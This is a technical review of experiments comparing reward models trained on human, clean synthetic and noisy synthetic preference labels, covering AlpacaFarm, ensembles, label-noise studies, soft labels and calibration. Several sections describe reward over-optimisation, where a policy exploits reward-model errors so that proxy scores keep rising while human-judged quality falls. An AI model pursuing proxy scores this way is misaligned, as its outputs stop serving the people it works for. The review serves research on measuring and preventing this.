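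## Reward models trained on human, clean synthetic and noisy synthetic labels

Few experiments have trained reward models on human and synthetic labels for the same task and compared the results. The most complete is still AlpacaFarm (2023), which compared human labels with both noisy and nearly noise-free synthetic labels.

### The AlpacaFarm experiment

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 example answers. They then had it write two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions and collected labels for these pairs from people and from simulated annotators.

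The human labels came from crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. The noisy simulated labels came from 13 prompted annotators: five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used the older Davinci003, all at temperature 1. The researchers then replaced half of these labels with random choices, which flips a quarter of all these labels on average. The clean simulated labels came from a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature zero.

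The researchers measured how much each source varied by comparing one label with the majority of three others from the same source. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. The single GPT-4 prompt had an error of 0.10 even at temperature zero, perhaps because the researchers shuffled the order of the answers and position bias changed some of the labels.

They trained reward models on these labels and used them to improve the language model through best-of-n selection, expert iteration (fine-tuning the model on its own best-of-n answers) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They measured quality as the win rate against Davinci003 on 805 test instructions. The last column of the table gives the human-judged win rate after PPO.

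| Source of labels | Held-out error | Over-optimisation | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| 13 prompted annotators, 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| 13 prompted annotators, no flips | 0.26 | No | Not tested |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 44% |

With human labels and with noisy simulated labels, win rates rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall. A researcher who relied on that prompt would have concluded that developers could safely optimise for much longer, and that choosing the best of 1,024 answers works much better than PPO. But with human labels and human judges, PPO had the higher win rate, at 55% against 51%.

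However, each of these curves had a different judge. People judged the models trained on human labels, the 13 annotators judged those trained on noisy simulated labels, and the GPT-4 prompt judged those trained on its own labels. The third curve therefore shows that quality kept rising as measured by GPT-4. The researchers did not collect human judgments along that curve, so people might have seen a decline in the same models.

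### How much noise it took

Dubois and colleagues then used best-of-n selection to test random label flips and disagreement among 13 prompted annotators separately. Without flips, win rates kept rising with n, whether the labels came from one prompt or all 13. Adding flips to the single prompt seemed to cause some over-optimisation, and combining flips with all 13 prompts caused the most. Random flips therefore caused most of the effect, and disagreement among prompted annotators was not enough to cause it alone.

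Their explanation is that variable labels make the reward model worse, which gives the optimisation more errors to exploit. A reward model can easily imitate labels generated with a single prompt, so it makes fewer errors.

The match with the human curve is partly a result of the design. The researchers tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that caused over-optimisation. They did not derive it from how often people err.

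The held-out errors suggest that human labels were less noisy than simulated labels with a quarter flipped. Suppose a source gives its usual answer with the same probability on every pair. An error of 0.26 then corresponds to a probability of 0.80. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers this probability to 0.65, which implies an error of 0.43, the same as the researchers measured. The human error of 0.35 corresponds to a probability of 0.73, which flipping about 12% of the labels would have produced. If the researchers varied the flip rate on the 13-annotator panel, flipping 17.5% of its labels already made them noisier than people's, yet caused no over-optimisation. In that case, something besides the amount of noise must have contributed to over-optimisation on human labels. People's preferences may be harder to predict from the text than GPT-4's.

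### Why the clean labels trained a better model

The clean labels gave a false picture of how far optimisation can go, but training on them produced a better model than training on the noisy ones. People preferred its answers to Davinci003's 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the model trained on noisy labels. Each win rate has a standard error of a little under two points, so the seven-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on the noisy labels produced no measurable improvement over the starting model.

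One reason is that flipping labels makes preferences harder to detect. If people would choose A over B 80% of the time, A leads by 60 points. Flipping a quarter of the labels reduces the split to 65 to 35, a lead of 30 points. In general, flipping a share f of the labels multiplies every lead by 1 − 2f. Detecting a lead half as large takes at least four times as many labels, but the simulator labeled the same 10,000 pairs. The panel also differed from the single prompt in more than noise, since it included weaker models and agreed with people slightly less often.

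Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. They recommend the noisy simulator for comparing training methods, and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use. The noisy simulator's ranking of 11 models and methods had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human data, or 0.94 excluding models that the researchers had not trained themselves.

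The experiment did not test whether clean labels make a reward model overconfident, because it did not compare predicted probabilities with human choice rates. Win rates are poor evidence of overconfidence, because a reward model that exaggerates the gaps between answers' scores can still push the language model towards answers that people like. Tuning the penalty strength also cancels any exaggeration that affects all gaps equally.

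The only hint about gap sizes is in the training settings. The researchers settled on a penalty ten times as strong for human labels as for simulated ones (0.02 against 0.002), and they note that the suitable range depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Under the formula for the best gap, choice rates of 73% and 65% imply gaps of 1.0 and 0.62. Noise would therefore justify a penalty only about 1.6 times as strong for human labels, far less than the tenfold difference the researchers used.

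### Later experiments with label noise

Later researchers have repeated parts of this design, mostly with other small models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of noise better than AlpacaFarm did. It used AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as the ground truth. This model labelled pairs of answers from a smaller language model. The researchers then trained much smaller reward models on the same pairs, with the labels either unchanged or 25% flipped.

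Under best-of-n selection, averaging the scores of five reward models led to over-optimisation with noisy labels but not with clean ones. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed, prevented over-optimisation in both cases. The gain over a single reward model was also larger with noisy labels, up to about 75% compared with 30% for clean ones. Since the five models differed only in their random starting points and the order of their data, they had probably learned different errors from the same flipped labels.

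Over-optimisation can still occur with clean labels, though. Coste and colleagues note that a 2022 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found it with noise-free labels at every reward model size tested. In that experiment, too, the reward models were much smaller than the judge and could not imitate it fully. AlpacaFarm's reward model started from a 7-billion-parameter model, and may have learned to predict the choices of one GPT-4 prompt more easily.

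AlpacaFarm also optimised less hard than Coste and colleagues did. Optimisation is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the selected answers have moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for the 1,024 answers AlpacaFarm normally used and 8.4 for the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues reached. Clean labels may therefore delay over-optimisation past the point where AlpacaFarm stopped.

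The 25% flip rate has become a convention. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) adopts it to resemble real data, and Coste and colleagues justify it by noting that annotators often disagree around 25% of the time. But a disagreement rate is different from a flip rate. If two annotators each err independently on about 15% of pairs, they disagree on about 25% of them.

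*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that human judges saw an improvement after 79 training steps with ordinary PPO and a severe decline by step 158, although the reward model's score rose throughout. In a separate test judged by a model, adding 15% label noise to the reward models' training data lowered the final quality under every algorithm.

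Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, varied the noise more systematically, from 5% to 50% of labels. A large reward model played the part of the true judge, and the researchers corrupted its labels in three ways:

- they flipped labels uniformly at random;
- they drew each choice from the Bradley-Terry formula, so that errors fell mostly on close pairs;
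- they added random errors to the scores before choosing the higher one.

They then used direct preference optimisation to train a 770-million-parameter model on the labels, for both summaries and dialogue. A ten-point increase in noise lowered the win rate over the starting model by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

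This pattern occurs, at least for random flips, because flipping labels shrinks every lead. Flipping 10% of labels leaves 80% of each lead. Flipping 40% leaves only 20%, and detecting it takes at least 25 times as many labels as it would without noise. Flipping 50% removes the lead entirely.

The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at equal rates, so a developer who cares only about win rates could use uniform flips as a stand-in for more realistic errors. This result does not show that uniform flips are suitable for calibrating a reward model, because Gao and colleagues did not examine the implied probabilities. They also counted every departure from the judge's ranking as an error, although a minority vote among people can be a real preference.

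Reward models can rank most responses correctly even when many of their training labels are random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were random, which is roughly AlpacaFarm's level of noise. With entirely random labels, it was 53.2%. Reward model accuracy is therefore a weak test of whether a simulator has the right amount of noise.

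### Human and Gemini labels on the same comparisons

In these experiments the researchers added the noise themselves, but *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) compared real human votes with a recent model's labels. Gemini 3 Flash relabelled 155,577 comparisons in which visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) had picked a winner. It had no option to call a tie, and it agreed with the visitor in 68.1% of cases. The other 31.9% are not necessarily errors by Gemini, because some of those votes may reflect minority preferences, and one vote per pair is too few to identify them.

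The researchers trained small reward models, with half a billion parameters, on different mixtures of the labels and tested them on 547 human votes about expert-level prompts. A model trained on 45,000 human labels had a lower log loss than one trained on more than twice as many Gemini labels (110,000). Combining the two sets worked better than using the Gemini labels alone, but no better than using the human labels alone. An appendix repeats the comparison with 77,000 labels of each kind, but reports the results only as plotted loss curves.

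The higher log loss could mean that synthetic labels make reward models overconfident, or that the models rank responses wrongly more often. Suppose a reward model picks the winner of 68% of human votes and always gives its choice a 68% chance. Its log loss is 0.63. The loss rises to 0.72 if the model makes the same choices but gives each one 85%, or if it still gives each choice 68% but is right only 56% of the time. Driss and colleagues report no pairwise accuracy for these reward models, so we can't tell which explanation applies. Dividing all the score gaps by a single number fitted to separate human votes would help distinguish them. If this removed most of the excess loss, the gaps had been too large, whereas if the excess came from wrong rankings, most of it would remain.

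Giving each training example its own weight improved the results. The method estimates how a small change in an example's weight would affect the loss on 3,000 human-labelled comparisons, and raises or lowers the weight accordingly. With these weights, training on Gemini labels alone came much closer to training on human labels, and training on a mixture of the two worked best. The weights could have helped by favouring the pairs on which Gemini agrees with people or by limiting the size of the gaps, so this result does not identify the original problem either.

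Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, use a small set of human labels more directly. They work on image generation, where a model judge may, for example, put style ahead of the photographic realism that people prefer. Such errors all point the same way, so collecting more synthetic labels does not average them out. Their method trains on the judge's labels for every pair, and adds a correction on the pairs that people have also labelled. If the judge gives A a probability g, and z is 1 or 0 according to the human choice, the training target for such a pair becomes

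g + (N/n)(z − g),

where N is the number of all pairs and n the number with human labels.

Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being preferred on a group of similar pairs, people choose A only 65% of the time, and a quarter of the pairs have human labels. On the labelled pairs, the target is 1.3 where the person chose A and −2.7 where the person chose B, so the average target is −0.1. On the other three-quarters, the target is 0.9. The average over the whole group is 0.65, which matches the human rate. The correction therefore removes the judge's overconfidence as well as its bias, provided people label a random selection of the pairs. With human labels on a quarter of the data, Pham and colleagues came close to the results of full human labelling. They tested the method on image models trained by direct preference optimisation, so its effect on a language reward model is unknown.

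### Labels from personas

No published experiment appears to have compared a reward model trained on the votes of persona-prompted judges with one trained on human votes. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) comes closest. Its training set has 10,000 pairs of responses written by GPT-4o-mini, one with a persona profile in the prompt and one without. The response written with the profile always counts as the winner, and training on these pairs improved performance on tests of personalisation.

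This procedure uses no votes from simulated people, and its labels contain no noise or disagreement. The labels therefore set no limit on the score gap wherever a reward model can recognise the personalised response. Li and colleagues collected votes from simulated personas, but used them to train judges rather than a reward model, and had no human votes for comparison.

### Learning from the spread of human labels

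Training on the full spread of human answers should limit a model's confidence where people disagree. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators disagree systematically, the distribution of their answers is a better training target than any single vote. The clearest comparison with synthetic labels uses images of handwritten digits.

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people look at images of digits and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible number. About six people judged each image. One set of images came from a generator that blends two digits into an ambiguous one. A digit-recognition model had already assigned probabilities to each of these images, which served as synthetic soft labels. People's majority answer differed from the synthetic label on about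 a third of these images.

The researchers trained the same networks on synthetic labels, on the human majority answer and on human soft labels. The table gives the results for one network, LeNet, on ambiguous images that people labelled differently. The KL divergence is the extra log loss from using the network's probabilities instead of the true share of people who chose each label, so zero is a perfect match.

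| Training labels | Accuracy against the human majority | KL divergence from human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic soft labels | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Human majority | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human soft labels | 65.1% | 0.48 |

The majority labels and the human soft labels have the same most likely digit for every image, so the spread of the answers explains why the divergence almost halves from majority labels to human soft labels. The synthetic labels did worst, partly because their top digit was often wrong and partly because their uncertainty was on the wrong images. In another network, the correlation between its confidence and the share of people who were unsure was −0.72 with human soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with synthetic labels. Soft labels are therefore no improvement if a model misplaces the uncertainty.

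Pavlovic and colleagues warn against applying their results to language tasks, where ambiguity has other causes. Their synthetic labels also came from a small digit classifier rather than a language model. But the same method, holding the majority answer fixed while changing the spread of answers, would be an equally good test for preference labels.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), a study of classification, reports a calibration error of 0.019 for a model trained on soft labels and 0.082 for one trained on majority votes. Training on single labels drawn at random from each item's human distribution worked as well as training on soft labels. A developer who has several votes per pair can therefore train on each vote separately instead of converting the votes into percentages, as long as the minority votes are kept.

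*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested smoothing, which moves every label towards an even split by the same amount. Smoothing brought the predictions closer to the human distribution overall, but it did not identify the items people were most uncertain about, whatever its strength. Flipping labels at a uniform rate has the same effect on the average label, so this result gives experimental support to the earlier objection to AlpacaFarm's noise.

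### Reward-model confidence and repeated human votes

A direct test of overconfidence would compare a reward model's probability for each pair with the share of people who choose each side. Most calibration studies use a single correct answer instead. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), for example, tests Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where one of four responses is correct. This is reasonable for mathematics, but for matters of taste it can make a model that matches human preferences look underconfident. If people split 65 to 35 in favor of A and the answer key always lists A, a model that gives A 65% will appear underconfident.

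*WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error of 2.76% for its reward model and 8.81% for an older one, ArmoRM. The error is the average difference between predicted probabilities and the frequency of correct choices. Before measuring it, the researchers used half of the test data to fit a curve that converts score gaps into probabilities. This fit corrects any inflation common to all gaps, so the low error does not show that the original gaps were the right size for training a language model.

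Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Excluding cases where all the preferences were slight, annotators picked different winners on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and traced most of the disagreements to matters such as length, format and vague prompts, and fewer to annotators' errors.

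They trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on Llama 3 8B, either on the majority label for each pair or on every vote as a separate example. They then recorded the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher. The table shows the results for MultiPref, along with those for Skywork, a larger ready-made reward model.

| Reward model | Pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice | Pairs that most annotators called a tie |
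|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 79% | 66% |
| Trained on all votes | 67% | 58% |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 84% | 76% |

On pairs where most people saw no difference, Skywork gave the higher-scoring response a 76% chance of being preferred. Some excess over 50% is unavoidable because the measure always uses the higher-scoring response, but 76% corresponds to a score gap of 1.15. Reward models trained on human preferences can therefore also be overconfident on close pairs, even with no synthetic labels in the comparison.

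Keeping the minority votes lowered the model's confidence, as the theory predicts, but the drop was about half in log-odds on both the agreed and the tied pairs. The model trained on all votes was closer to people on the ties but probably too cautious on the agreed pairs, where 67% is well below the share that the votes suggest. The true share is uncertain, because four unopposed votes do not prove that everybody would agree. The model still failed to distinguish close pairs from clear ones, and no overall adjustment of its confidence could fix that.

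Models from both kinds of training scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. For one of the HelpSteer2 models, which predicts ratings on a five-point scale, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide spread can signal disagreement. They measured how often a model ranks a random pair of responses that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5. Their model, trained on the individual votes of real annotators, scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models.
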